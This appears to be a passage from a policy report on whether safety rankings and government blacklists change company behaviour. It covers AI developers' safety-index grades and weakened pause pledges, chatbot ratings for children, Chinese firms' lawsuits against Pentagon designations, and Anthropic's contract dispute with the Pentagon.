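The ranking plausibly helped, since Anthropic made its promise in reply to the ranker. SB 53 is another possible explanation, because it protects staff who report serious risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. But the other three companies received the same request and faced much the same law, so neither the request nor the law explains why only Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic may have cared more about the ranking because it was already in the lead, or its policy may have been less embarrassing to publish.

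Published whistleblowing policies are also weak evidence of how staff fare when they use them. In 2026 reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on some later stages of the process, such as how the company investigates a complaint.

### Outside testing and experiments with volunteers

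The most important agreements on outside testing came before the first ranking. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute test their models before release. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had already given early access to the British institute and to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Google DeepMind had paid several outside groups to test one of its models for a few weeks.

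Outside testing has since broadened, and in 2026 OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment partly because it worked with a wider range of testers. The Future of Life Institute still found almost no independent review of companies' own evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. It drew criticism for this, but other companies may do the same, since none of them disclosed how their outside tests relate to internal use.

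Companies did worse on expensive tests such as human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model. In 2024 Anthropic ran one on harmful biological questions with 30 participants, and Meta ran one on hacking with 62 volunteers. The July 2025 edition praised Anthropic for its biological trials. In July 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model in the index, although uplift trials had been an indicator in every edition. The companies may have relied on trials with earlier models. But repeating a trial for each new release takes volunteers, experts and weeks of work, and companies have little reason to pay for that to satisfy one indicator out of 37.

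### Requests the companies met and requests they didn't

xAI made several promises in its first survey response. Asked whether it had a safety team, it answered "Not yet but interviews starting". It said it would soon write up protections for whistleblowers and would set a limit on acceptable risk in a forthcoming policy. When the survey asked about an internal audit team, the employee or adviser filling it in, who gave his name as Dan, replied that he looked around and went to various random meetings.

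Nineteen months later, xAI had published the promised risk policy. But the reviewers found that nothing in it connected a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, so xAI had apparently not kept its other promise, which required hiring people.

The other companies' responses follow a similar pattern:

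| Request | When the Institute made it | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the survey | December 2025, to Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Meta answered; the other two did not |
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | July 2025, to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Anthropic published one |
| Publish a safety framework | July 2025, to Zhipu AI and DeepSeek | Neither published one |
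| Set measurable danger thresholds | December 2025, to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others | The Institute repeated the request to all three |

A measurable threshold is risky for a company because it can later force the company to hold back a product. If the threshold is vague, the company can later decide that its model falls below it. Meeting the first two requests involves no such risk.

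### Who answers the survey

Answering the survey is the company response most clearly caused by the ranking, since the survey would not exist without it. Two of six companies answered in the first edition, followed by three of seven, five of eight and five of nine in later editions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, believes the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies and sees the increased participation as a sign that they care.

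The early responses contradict disclosure theory, which predicts that the best companies answer first. In December 2024, none of the three highest-scoring companies answered. OpenAI declined to support the project, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind only pointed the Institute to documents they had already published. Zhipu AI and xAI, which did answer, finished fourth and fifth of six.

The companies that answered the survey may have had more to gain than Anthropic. Anthropic had already published a good deal about itself, so answering that edition's 85 questions offered it little beyond extra work. Participation rose after the Institute cut the survey to 34 questions. By 2026, only the four lowest-scoring companies did not respond, as the theory predicts.

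Zhipu AI counted as a participant in the first survey even though it answered several questions with "Not convenient to disclose."

### Did the worst-rated companies improve most?

The lowest-scoring AI companies have fallen further behind the highest-scoring ones, though they should have caught up if they behaved like Chatterji and Toffel's poorly rated polluters. In December 2024 the top three companies averaged 0.83 points more than the other three in the index. In July 2026 the gap between the same two groups was 1.37 points.

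Meta, the exception, came last in the first edition with an F and has risen in every edition since. Between the last two editions its grade for current harms fell, but it improved in four other domains, most of all in information sharing, where it answered the survey for the first time. It also extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers noticed a change in its attitude towards advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle, which explains the improvement at least as well as the F does.

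xAI started just above Meta and ended below its own starting point. Z.ai also lost ground overall. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, which looks more like noise in the grading than a company reforming and then relapsing.

OpenAI started in the middle of the ranking and gained the most over the whole period, 0.96 points. Its customers include large businesses and governments that may ask about safety, so a poor grade could harm it more than it would harm a company that gives its models away. If so, the decision model would explain why OpenAI responded and DeepSeek didn't. But with only six companies and a changing method, you can find a case to support almost any explanation.

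### What happened to the pledges to pause

Companies have also withdrawn commitments that earned them credit with graders. The Seoul commitments required each signatory to set out when it would stop developing a model because it could not keep its risks acceptable. By July 2026, reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

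The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, allowed for pausing development if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

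Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The companies' reasoning is therefore about competition, and it isn't absurd. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careful one loses customers and influence, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. The Institute's reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, none will stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

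A pause pledge is an example of what Quek calls tied hands. Companies can be expected to break such a pledge once keeping it threatens their market share, unless somebody punishes them for breaking it. In 2024 no model was close to the thresholds for a pause, so companies gave up almost nothing by making the pledges. By 2026 they were holding back some models as too dangerous for general release, and a unilateral pause had become a real possibility.

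The ranking barely penalized Anthropic for withdrawing its pledge. Between December 2025 and July 2026, when the withdrawal took place, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and its overall score fell by 0.01. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's framework grades had also risen in the first edition published after they added their own escape clauses. The reviewers were judging whole documents, and Anthropic's new policy is more detailed and commits it to outside audits. Still, a company watching these grades would learn that it can withdraw its most demanding promise and more than make up the lost marks with better documentation.

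In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each publicly endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would start or end the pause. A company that makes such a pledge doesn't have to slow down as long as one major competitor refuses, so a careless company could make it as readily as a careful one.

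### A transparency index that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and partner universities, measures only what companies disclose. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses, so the score depends less on a reviewer's judgement than a letter grade does.

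In October 2023 the researchers scored ten companies from public information, and the average was 37. For the May 2024 edition they asked companies to submit reports about themselves. Fourteen took part, and the average rose to 58. The companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. This is good evidence that a ranking can produce disclosure, because much of the information became public through the ranking itself.

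In December 2025 the average fell back 18 points, to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers concluded that transparency had deteriorated. But they had also introduced harder indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall in the average overstates how much the original companies reduced their disclosure.

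Most of the large American developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in coming first. If so, a ranking can get the lowest-scoring companies to improve but has little effect on them after that. That would fit Meta's progress in the safety index, though not xAI's.

### Chatbots and children

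Common Sense Media rates individual products rather than companies, which makes it easier to see whether anything changed. It tests them with accounts that pose as children or teenagers.

In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini "high risk" for children and teenagers, partly because the versions for young users seemed to be the adult product with some extra filters. Google disputed the assessment, telling TechCrunch that the testers seemed to have used features unavailable to minors. But it also admitted that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended, and added safeguards. This is the clearest case here of a company changing a product in response to a rating, and the change followed from specific faults that engineers could reproduce and fix.

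Other changes had several possible causes. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Character.AI, one of the companies they tested, announced six months later that it would end open-ended chats for minors. By then, bereaved parents had sued the company. When it explained the decision, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

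In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed "sensual" conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. Later that month, Meta's chatbot was rated "unacceptable", and within days Meta said it would train the chatbot not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. The rating probably added little to the pressure Meta already faced.

Both companies gave up some use of their products by teenagers, a bigger sacrifice than publishing a policy would have been. Parents can also act on a bad rating immediately by taking the app off a child's phone, while no comparable group follows the grades for existential safety.

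### What the companies said about their grades

Public replies to the AI Safety Index have been short. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Reuters that the company would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable. The statement neither disputed the grade nor promised a particular change. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response to reporters.

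Mistral came last in July 2026, on its first appearance. It told Axios that the index penalises its approach of developing open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. In its view, business customers should build in the safety controls that suit them, and leaving those decisions to a few companies "behind closed doors" is itself a risk. AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, quotes Tegmark as saying that the Institute contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and received no answer.

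Mistral's objection is partly right, because one indicator scores developers on whether they can stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. This is very hard once anyone can download the model, and in 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for releasing its models this way. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Mistral has also published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, which a company can do even if its models are open.

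DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond to either of their last two surveys. None of these public replies mentioned lost customers, revenue or investment. Mistral's came closest, because it also argues that business customers should buy open models. The lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that ignoring the grades costs companies little, since a company might hide a commercial loss to avoid alarming investors. Still, companies that sue over government lists usually describe their losses in detail, since a court may require it.

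### Criticisms of the rankers

The most common criticism is about who does the grading. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. The Institute openly says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. In response to the criticism, it says that it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gives them fixed grading standards and publishes the evidence they used.

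A pessimistic panel would lower every company's grade, so pessimism alone can't explain why Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's. The reviewers' views could still affect the order through an indicator that rewards companies whose leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Mistral's leaders have played those risks down, and if they are right, the company is losing marks for an accurate opinion.

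Another complaint is that the grades treat small companies like large ones. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute planned to give xAI and Zhipu AI a bonus of a third of a grade because they were smaller, and told the reviewers about it. It dropped the bonus for simplicity after they had finished grading. According to the Institute, the companies would have ranked in the same order either way. But a reviewer who expected the bonus may have graded those two more harshly than they otherwise would have.

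Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the Institute's own panel. One reviewer in 2026 called the current harms domain, which relies heavily on benchmarks, "not a fully representative assessment" because standard tests miss problems such as delusions or self-harm among heavy chatbot users. Another warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present themselves as safer than their competitors although they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The Institute accepts the first point and treats good benchmark results as a minimum. Its new indicator on real incidents partly addresses the problem but makes the latest grades harder to compare with earlier ones.

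## Chinese technology companies on United States lists: lawsuits and changed conduct

Unlike AI companies with low safety grades, Chinese companies that sue over the Pentagon's 1260H list describe their losses at length, often in sworn statements. Their court filings are some of the best public evidence of how a designation harms a company. But lawyers write these documents to win a case, and the law gives them reasons to stress some kinds of harm over others.

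### How to read a complaint

A lawsuit can take years, so a company that is losing customers often asks for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the designation while the case continues. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the test. The company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour the injunction.

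Harm is irreparable when no later judgment can remedy it. Lost income normally doesn't qualify, because a court can order the losing side to pay compensation. Damage to a company's reputation often does, because it is hard to measure in money. Even a lawyer whose client cares mainly about sales therefore has good reason to emphasize reputation, and that emphasis in a complaint is only weak evidence that the managers care more about reputation than income.

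The incentive is weaker when the defendant is the government, which is generally immune from claims for damages. A company that loses $50 million in sales because of a designation can't recover the money even if it later wins its case. Judges may count such a loss as irreparable, but only if it is large. Companies suing the Pentagon therefore do best to plead both kinds of harm and connect them by showing that customers left because of the label.

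Constitutional claims have a different test. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to reply. Damage to a company's reputation alone doesn't trigger this protection. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the company must also show that it has lost a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts, or that the stigma largely prevents it from operating.

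Law firms advise their clients with these tests in mind. After the drone maker DJI lost in a lower court in 2025, White & Case told companies that a successful challenge needs "the right factual record" and early preparation. Companies that follow this advice will arrive in court with well-documented losses, even if those losses were not their main concern at first.

A sworn statement that a particular customer cancelled a particular project is better evidence than a general claim of stigma, which is easy to make. The government can contest the sworn statement, and the person who signs it risks prosecution for perjury.

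### Xiaomi

The Pentagon named the smartphone maker Xiaomi a Communist Chinese military company on January 14, 2021. It acted under the law that preceded the 1260H list, so President Trump's ban on American investment applied. The Pentagon's reasons included Xiaomi's spending on 5G and artificial intelligence and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun.

Xiaomi argued in its lawsuit that the investment ban would cut it off from American capital and that the military label would hurt its standing with partners and customers. In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing because he found no substantial evidence of ties to the Chinese military, according to The Epoch Times' *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump’s Investment Ban* (2021). The Biden administration did not challenge the ruling, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May. Also in May, the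 same judge granted Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, a similar order.

Contreras found that the Pentagon's file contained too little evidence that Xiaomi had military ties, but he did not find that the company had none. The government decided not to defend the file.

### Hesai and DJI

Hesai makes light-based distance sensors (lidar), mostly for cars. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional reasons and evidence.

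The Pentagon argued that Hesai contributes to China's defence industry. Part of its evidence was an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which supplies the Chinese military. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), the Pentagon added the article to the court record late, three weeks after Hesai had asked for judgment, and blamed an administrative error. Judge Paul Friedman considered the article anyway and upheld the listing in July 2025.

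Hesai's complaint described a damaged reputation, a sharp fall in its share price, lost business and a shelved project in the United States, according to *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed Friedman's judgment. Judge Garcia (2026) explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation. The listing also automatically excluded Hesai from some government contracts and financial support. This exclusion was the legal loss that the stigma-plus test requires, and Hesai did not have to name a contract that it wanted.

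The Pentagon argued that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state, for example by spinning off assets or concealing who owns them. This worry is reasonable in general, but the judges found that it did not apply to Hesai, which was already on the list and knew of the Pentagon's interest.

The court nevertheless left the listing in place. It followed its earlier decisions on terrorism designations, which let the government fix its procedure without first lifting the designation. The Pentagon must now show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a new decision. Hesai won its appeal after more than two years in court, but it is still designated and appears on the June 2026 list.

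DJI has been on the Pentagon's list since October 2022 and sued two years later. The Pentagon's main public reason for relisting it in January 2025 was that a Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center. A total of 1,636 organisations held this status, which brought tax breaks and subsidies, according to a news article in the Pentagon's file.

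DJI said it had "lost business deals, been stigmatized as a national security threat" and been barred from contracts with several federal agencies, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Judge rules that drone maker DJI is affiliated with China’s defense industry*. On appeal, DJI added that one of its largest American contractors and another major client had stopped buying its drones.

Friedman rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons but upheld the listing in September 2025. He gave the Pentagon significant deference because the matter concerned national security and because outsiders have trouble establishing who owns DJI, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025).

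The appeals court mostly agreed. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote that the Pentagon needed only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The Pentagon could infer from the article that DJI was receiving the benefits, although the article identified no payment to DJI under the programme. DJI also objected that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same status. The judges saw no sign that the Pentagon had considered those companies and decided to leave them off.

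DJI's due process claim failed four days before Hesai's succeeded. DJI argued only that the stigma of being listed had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. The listing also excluded DJI from Pentagon contracts, but its lawyers had not properly raised that argument on appeal. Garcia wrote both opinions, and the results differed more because of what the lawyers argued than because of how much the listing harmed each company.

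DJI won one point on appeal. The court ruled that the unclassified evidence could not by itself support the Pentagon's finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of that finding, and a judge will now examine the classified evidence for the first time, according to *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* (Tom's Hardware). DJI stays on the list in the meantime. The June 2026 edition of the list gives new reasons for including it, among them an alleged affiliation with China's paramilitary police, so DJI may remain listed even if it completely defeats the 2025 listing.

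### WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies. It isn't an AI developer, but its case has produced an unusually detailed public account of how customers react to a 1260H listing. The company had a lot to lose, because about 70% of the $6.7 billion it earned in 2025 came from American customers.

The Pentagon listed WuXi on June 8, 2026, and WuXi sued three days later. The Pentagon gave its public reason in a single sentence, which said that WuXi was indirectly owned by the body that supervises China's state enterprises and indirectly affiliated with China's defence-industry regulator and army. WuXi saw the internal report behind this sentence only after suing.

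Judge James Boasberg found that the Pentagon had misread the sources for its report. For example, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the portfolio of a fund belonging to a state aviation company, but the Pentagon concluded that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's actual holding at about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

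The claims of affiliation were similarly flawed. The Pentagon reported that WuXi had conducted drug studies in partnership with Chinese universities and a military hospital. Its source, a table of government approvals, listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as third-party laboratories. Other organisations had applied for the approvals, and the applicant for the military hospital study was the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Boasberg noted that the University of Michigan was more closely connected to one such study than WuXi was, so by the Pentagon's logic the university could also count as a Chinese military company.

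The harm to WuXi was easy to document. Customers paused projects, cancelled a planned collaboration and moved existing work to competitors. A supplier stopped shipments, citing the designation. Two customers that ended or redirected programmes said they needed to protect their government funding. The government had not yet decided whether to apply the BIOSECURE Act, the law on biotechnology suppliers, to WuXi, so none of these companies had to act. This is direct evidence that customers can leave a listed company well before any rule requires it.

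The government replied that these losses were small beside WuXi's revenue. The opinion refers to millions of dollars, and even $10 million would be about 0.15% of WuXi's $6.7 billion revenue. *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec* (Tao, 2026) reports that WuXi's revenue and profit rose in the first half of 2026, although that half ended only three weeks after the listing. Boasberg answered that the losses were still growing. He also doubted that customers who left would return, since they would have to move their drug programmes a second time, testing the production process again and sending more documents to the drug regulator.

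The judge granted the injunction on August 7. *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Pentagon removed WuXi in November "without prejudice to relisting". The Pentagon can therefore list WuXi again if it finds better evidence or describes the existing evidence accurately.

### Alibaba

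Alibaba sued in June 2026, soon after the Pentagon listed it as an affiliate of China's industry ministry and of the body that supervises state enterprises. Its complaint said these findings had "no basis in fact or law", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba denied any military ties and said it had built its products for retail, logistics and business computing. The company asked the court to remove it from the list.

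Even if this denial is true of Alibaba's products, the company could still meet the legal definition of a Chinese military company. Affiliation with the industry ministry is enough to qualify, and the statute defines affiliation as a "close formal or informal association". Alibaba's stronger argument may be that a large Chinese internet company cannot avoid dealing with the ministry that regulates it, and that ordinary regulation is not a close association. The WuXi ruling would support this argument, because Boasberg required the Pentagon to explain why a relationship was close enough to count.

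Alibaba also claimed violations of due process and free speech. The free-speech claim, which is unusual among these cases, concerns Alibaba's lobbyists, the most visible business partners it lost. All of its more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew after the listing, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*. In the complaint, Alibaba said it had lost "its voice across the whole of its dealings with the federal government".

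Alibaba lost its lobbyists more because of a legal restriction than because of damage to its reputation. A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also worked for listed firms. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* explains that lobbyists had to choose between their Chinese clients and defence contractors, and they kept the contractors. WuXi's customers, by contrast, left before any such rule applied to them. Losing its lobbyists also made it harder for Alibaba to repair the damage to its reputation.

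A federal judge in California, Eumi Lee, suspended the lobbying restriction for Alibaba on October 26. She did not rule on the listing itself, because she wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence first, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). Alibaba therefore remains on the list.

The Hesai decision should make Alibaba's due process claim easier to argue, since a listing takes the same right to compete for contracts from both companies. But judges in California do not have to follow the appeals court in Washington. If Alibaba wins on this point alone, it will probably get to see the Pentagon's evidence and have a chance to reply, as Hesai did.

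### What the companies objected to

The table sorts the main objections by type, with each company's status in November 2026.

| Company | Reputational | Financial | Factual | Procedural | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Military label would put off partners and customers | Loss of American investors | Too little evidence of military ties | Listing was unconstitutional | Removed in May 2021 |
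| Hesai | Serious injury to its name | Lower share price, lost business, shelved project | Misread law and too little evidence | No notice or chance to reply | Listed; Pentagon must reconsider |
| DJI | Stigma as a security threat | Lost deals and clients | Too little evidence of state assistance | No notice or chance to reply | Listed; court must review classified evidence |
| WuXi AppTec | Branded part of China's military | Cancelled and redirected contracts | Pentagon misread its sources | No adequate notice or hearing | Removed; Pentagon may relist it |
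| Alibaba | Rejects the military label | Loss of its lobbying firms | No affiliation that meets the law | Denied due process and free speech | Listed; main claim undecided |

Every company raised all four kinds of objection, as the legal tests encourage, so it is hard to tell from the complaints what worried the managers. The rulings are more informative. The two companies that persuaded a judge that the evidence was probably inadequate are off the list, while Hesai, which won on procedure, is still on it. Reputational harm helped the companies get a hearing, but none of them got off the list by proving that harm.

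How quickly each company sued is another clue to how urgent its financial harm was. WuXi said in sworn statements that contracts disappeared within days, and it sued almost at once. DJI was on the list for two years before it sued, and in that time it petitioned the Pentagon for removal and kept its lead in the market. WuXi's quick lawsuit is better evidence of urgent harm than the wording of either complaint.

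### What SenseTime and Zhipu did instead

The Commerce Department's Entity List has affected some Chinese AI companies more directly, because it can cut them off from American technology. The department added SenseTime, a maker of facial-recognition software, in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Both companies publicly rejected the allegations, but neither appears to have sued.

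Companies on the Entity List rarely sue, partly because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency, the rules that Xiaomi and WuXi used successfully. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, tried to get round this exemption and lost in the appeals court in Washington in 2022. So a company's decision not to sue over its Entity List designation is poor evidence that the allegations against it are true.

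SenseTime's clearest response to the concern about Xinjiang was to sell its stake in a security joint venture there in April 2019. The Commerce Department listed the company anyway six months later. The sale may have been too small a change to satisfy officials, since SenseTime still sold surveillance software elsewhere in China.

SenseTime's later changes mostly reduced the effect of the restrictions on it. The company told investors that the Entity List restriction applied to its Beijing subsidiary, not the whole group, which left other parts of the group freer to buy technology. When the Treasury Department banned Americans from investing in SenseTime in December 2021, the company postponed its Hong Kong share sale, excluded American investors and completed the sale later that month. Chinese state-backed funds bought a large part of the offering.

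Zhipu followed a similar course. State-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it within months of its addition to the Entity List. In January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong and announced an image-generation model trained entirely on chips from Huawei, which is also on the list. Abroad, it adopted the Z.ai name and released models that anyone could download, so it could win foreign users without American suppliers.

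| Change | Does it address the stated concern? | Does it make the restriction easier to bear? |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime sells its Xinjiang joint venture | Partly | No |
| SenseTime separates its listed subsidiary from the rest of the group | No | Yes |
| Both companies raise money from Chinese state-backed funds | No, and it may deepen the concern | Yes |
| Both companies list shares in Hong Kong | No | Yes |
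| Zhipu trains a model on Huawei chips | No | Yes |

It is hard to tell how much of this the designations caused. State funds had invested in Zhipu before 2025, Beijing was urging every developer to use domestic chips, and Chinese AI companies that weren't on the list also released open models. SenseTime's exclusion of American investors is the clearest exception, since it followed directly from the Treasury's ban.

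If the designations did push the companies towards state money and domestic suppliers, they weakened Washington's influence over those companies. A company that no longer needs American chips or investors has less to gain from satisfying American officials. Closer financial ties to the Chinese state also make it easier for the Pentagon to justify a later 1260H listing.

DJI's conduct also does not match the reason for its listing, though the mismatch is milder. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) reports DJI's statement that it condemns the use of its drones in combat and has taken active steps to prevent it. Preventing combat use could reduce harm, but the reason the courts upheld was Chinese government assistance, which those steps do not affect. DJI would come closer to addressing that reason by giving up its technology-centre status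 and showing that it receives no subsidies.

### Whether suing is a sign of innocence

Many listed companies protested without going to court. Global Times' *WuXi AppTec sues US Defense Department over ‘wrongful’ military-linked designation* (2026) reports that several issued statements rejecting the label after the June 2026 list came out. Tencent and the battery maker CATL had both called their January 2025 listings a mistake and said they might take legal action, but neither appears to have done so.

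Suing was weak evidence that the companies' claims were true, because it exposed little of their own records. WuXi's chief executive explained under oath how its laboratories work with hospitals, but Boasberg declined to rely on the explanation because it was not in the Pentagon's file. DJI's lawyers asserted that the company had never received assistance through its technology-centre status, but the appeals court dismissed this as self-serving.

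The amount of American business at stake explains somewhat better which companies sued. WuXi depended on American customers, Hesai's shares traded on Nasdaq, Xiaomi was about to lose its American investors and DJI dominated the American drone market. But Tencent and CATL also had money at stake and did not sue, perhaps because they expected to lose or preferred to negotiate with the Pentagon in private.

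Winning a lawsuit is somewhat better evidence against the government's allegations than filing one. Xiaomi and WuXi showed that the government's published reasons were weak, which should make readers less confident in those allegations. Boasberg added, however, that he had not found WuXi to be free of security concerns. Hesai's win is even weaker evidence about its military ties, because the judges decided only that the Pentagon should have let it respond.

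WuXi's conduct before its designation is stronger evidence of its innocence than its lawsuit. It briefed the Pentagon in August 2024, answered follow-up questions in writing, met officials again in November 2025 and offered further answers on the day of the listing. Lying to federal officials is a crime, and false answers could have given the Pentagon better grounds for listing the company than the ones it eventually used. A guilty company might still have taken that risk if it thought officials couldn't check its answers, but it would have been safer to say nothing until the case reached court.

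## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk

The Chinese companies argued with the Pentagon about their owners and their ties to ministries in Beijing. Anthropic's dispute instead began over two conditions in a contract, and the Pentagon had already cleared the company for top-secret work. The court record also contains more of the government's side than usual, including three months of e-mails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him.

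### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

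Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, so legality alone was not enough protection. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

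In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers began to report on the dispute. The private e-mails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it. On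 February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Four orders in a week

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth issued an order that went well beyond the government's own purchases. The formal designations came the next week, under both Section 3252 and FASCSA.

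| Order | What it banned | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Any federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | Lin stopped agencies from carrying it out on March 26 and ruled against them in August |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Lin suspended it on March 26; the government later conceded that no statute allowed it |
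| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin suspended it on March 26 and ruled it unlawful in August |
| FASCSA designation, March 3 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September |

The Pentagon's entire written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". But he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an e-mail to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract on the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notices.

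Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal, but other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its restricted Mythos model, and Amodei discussed it with the White House. According to press reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying the model around the same time.

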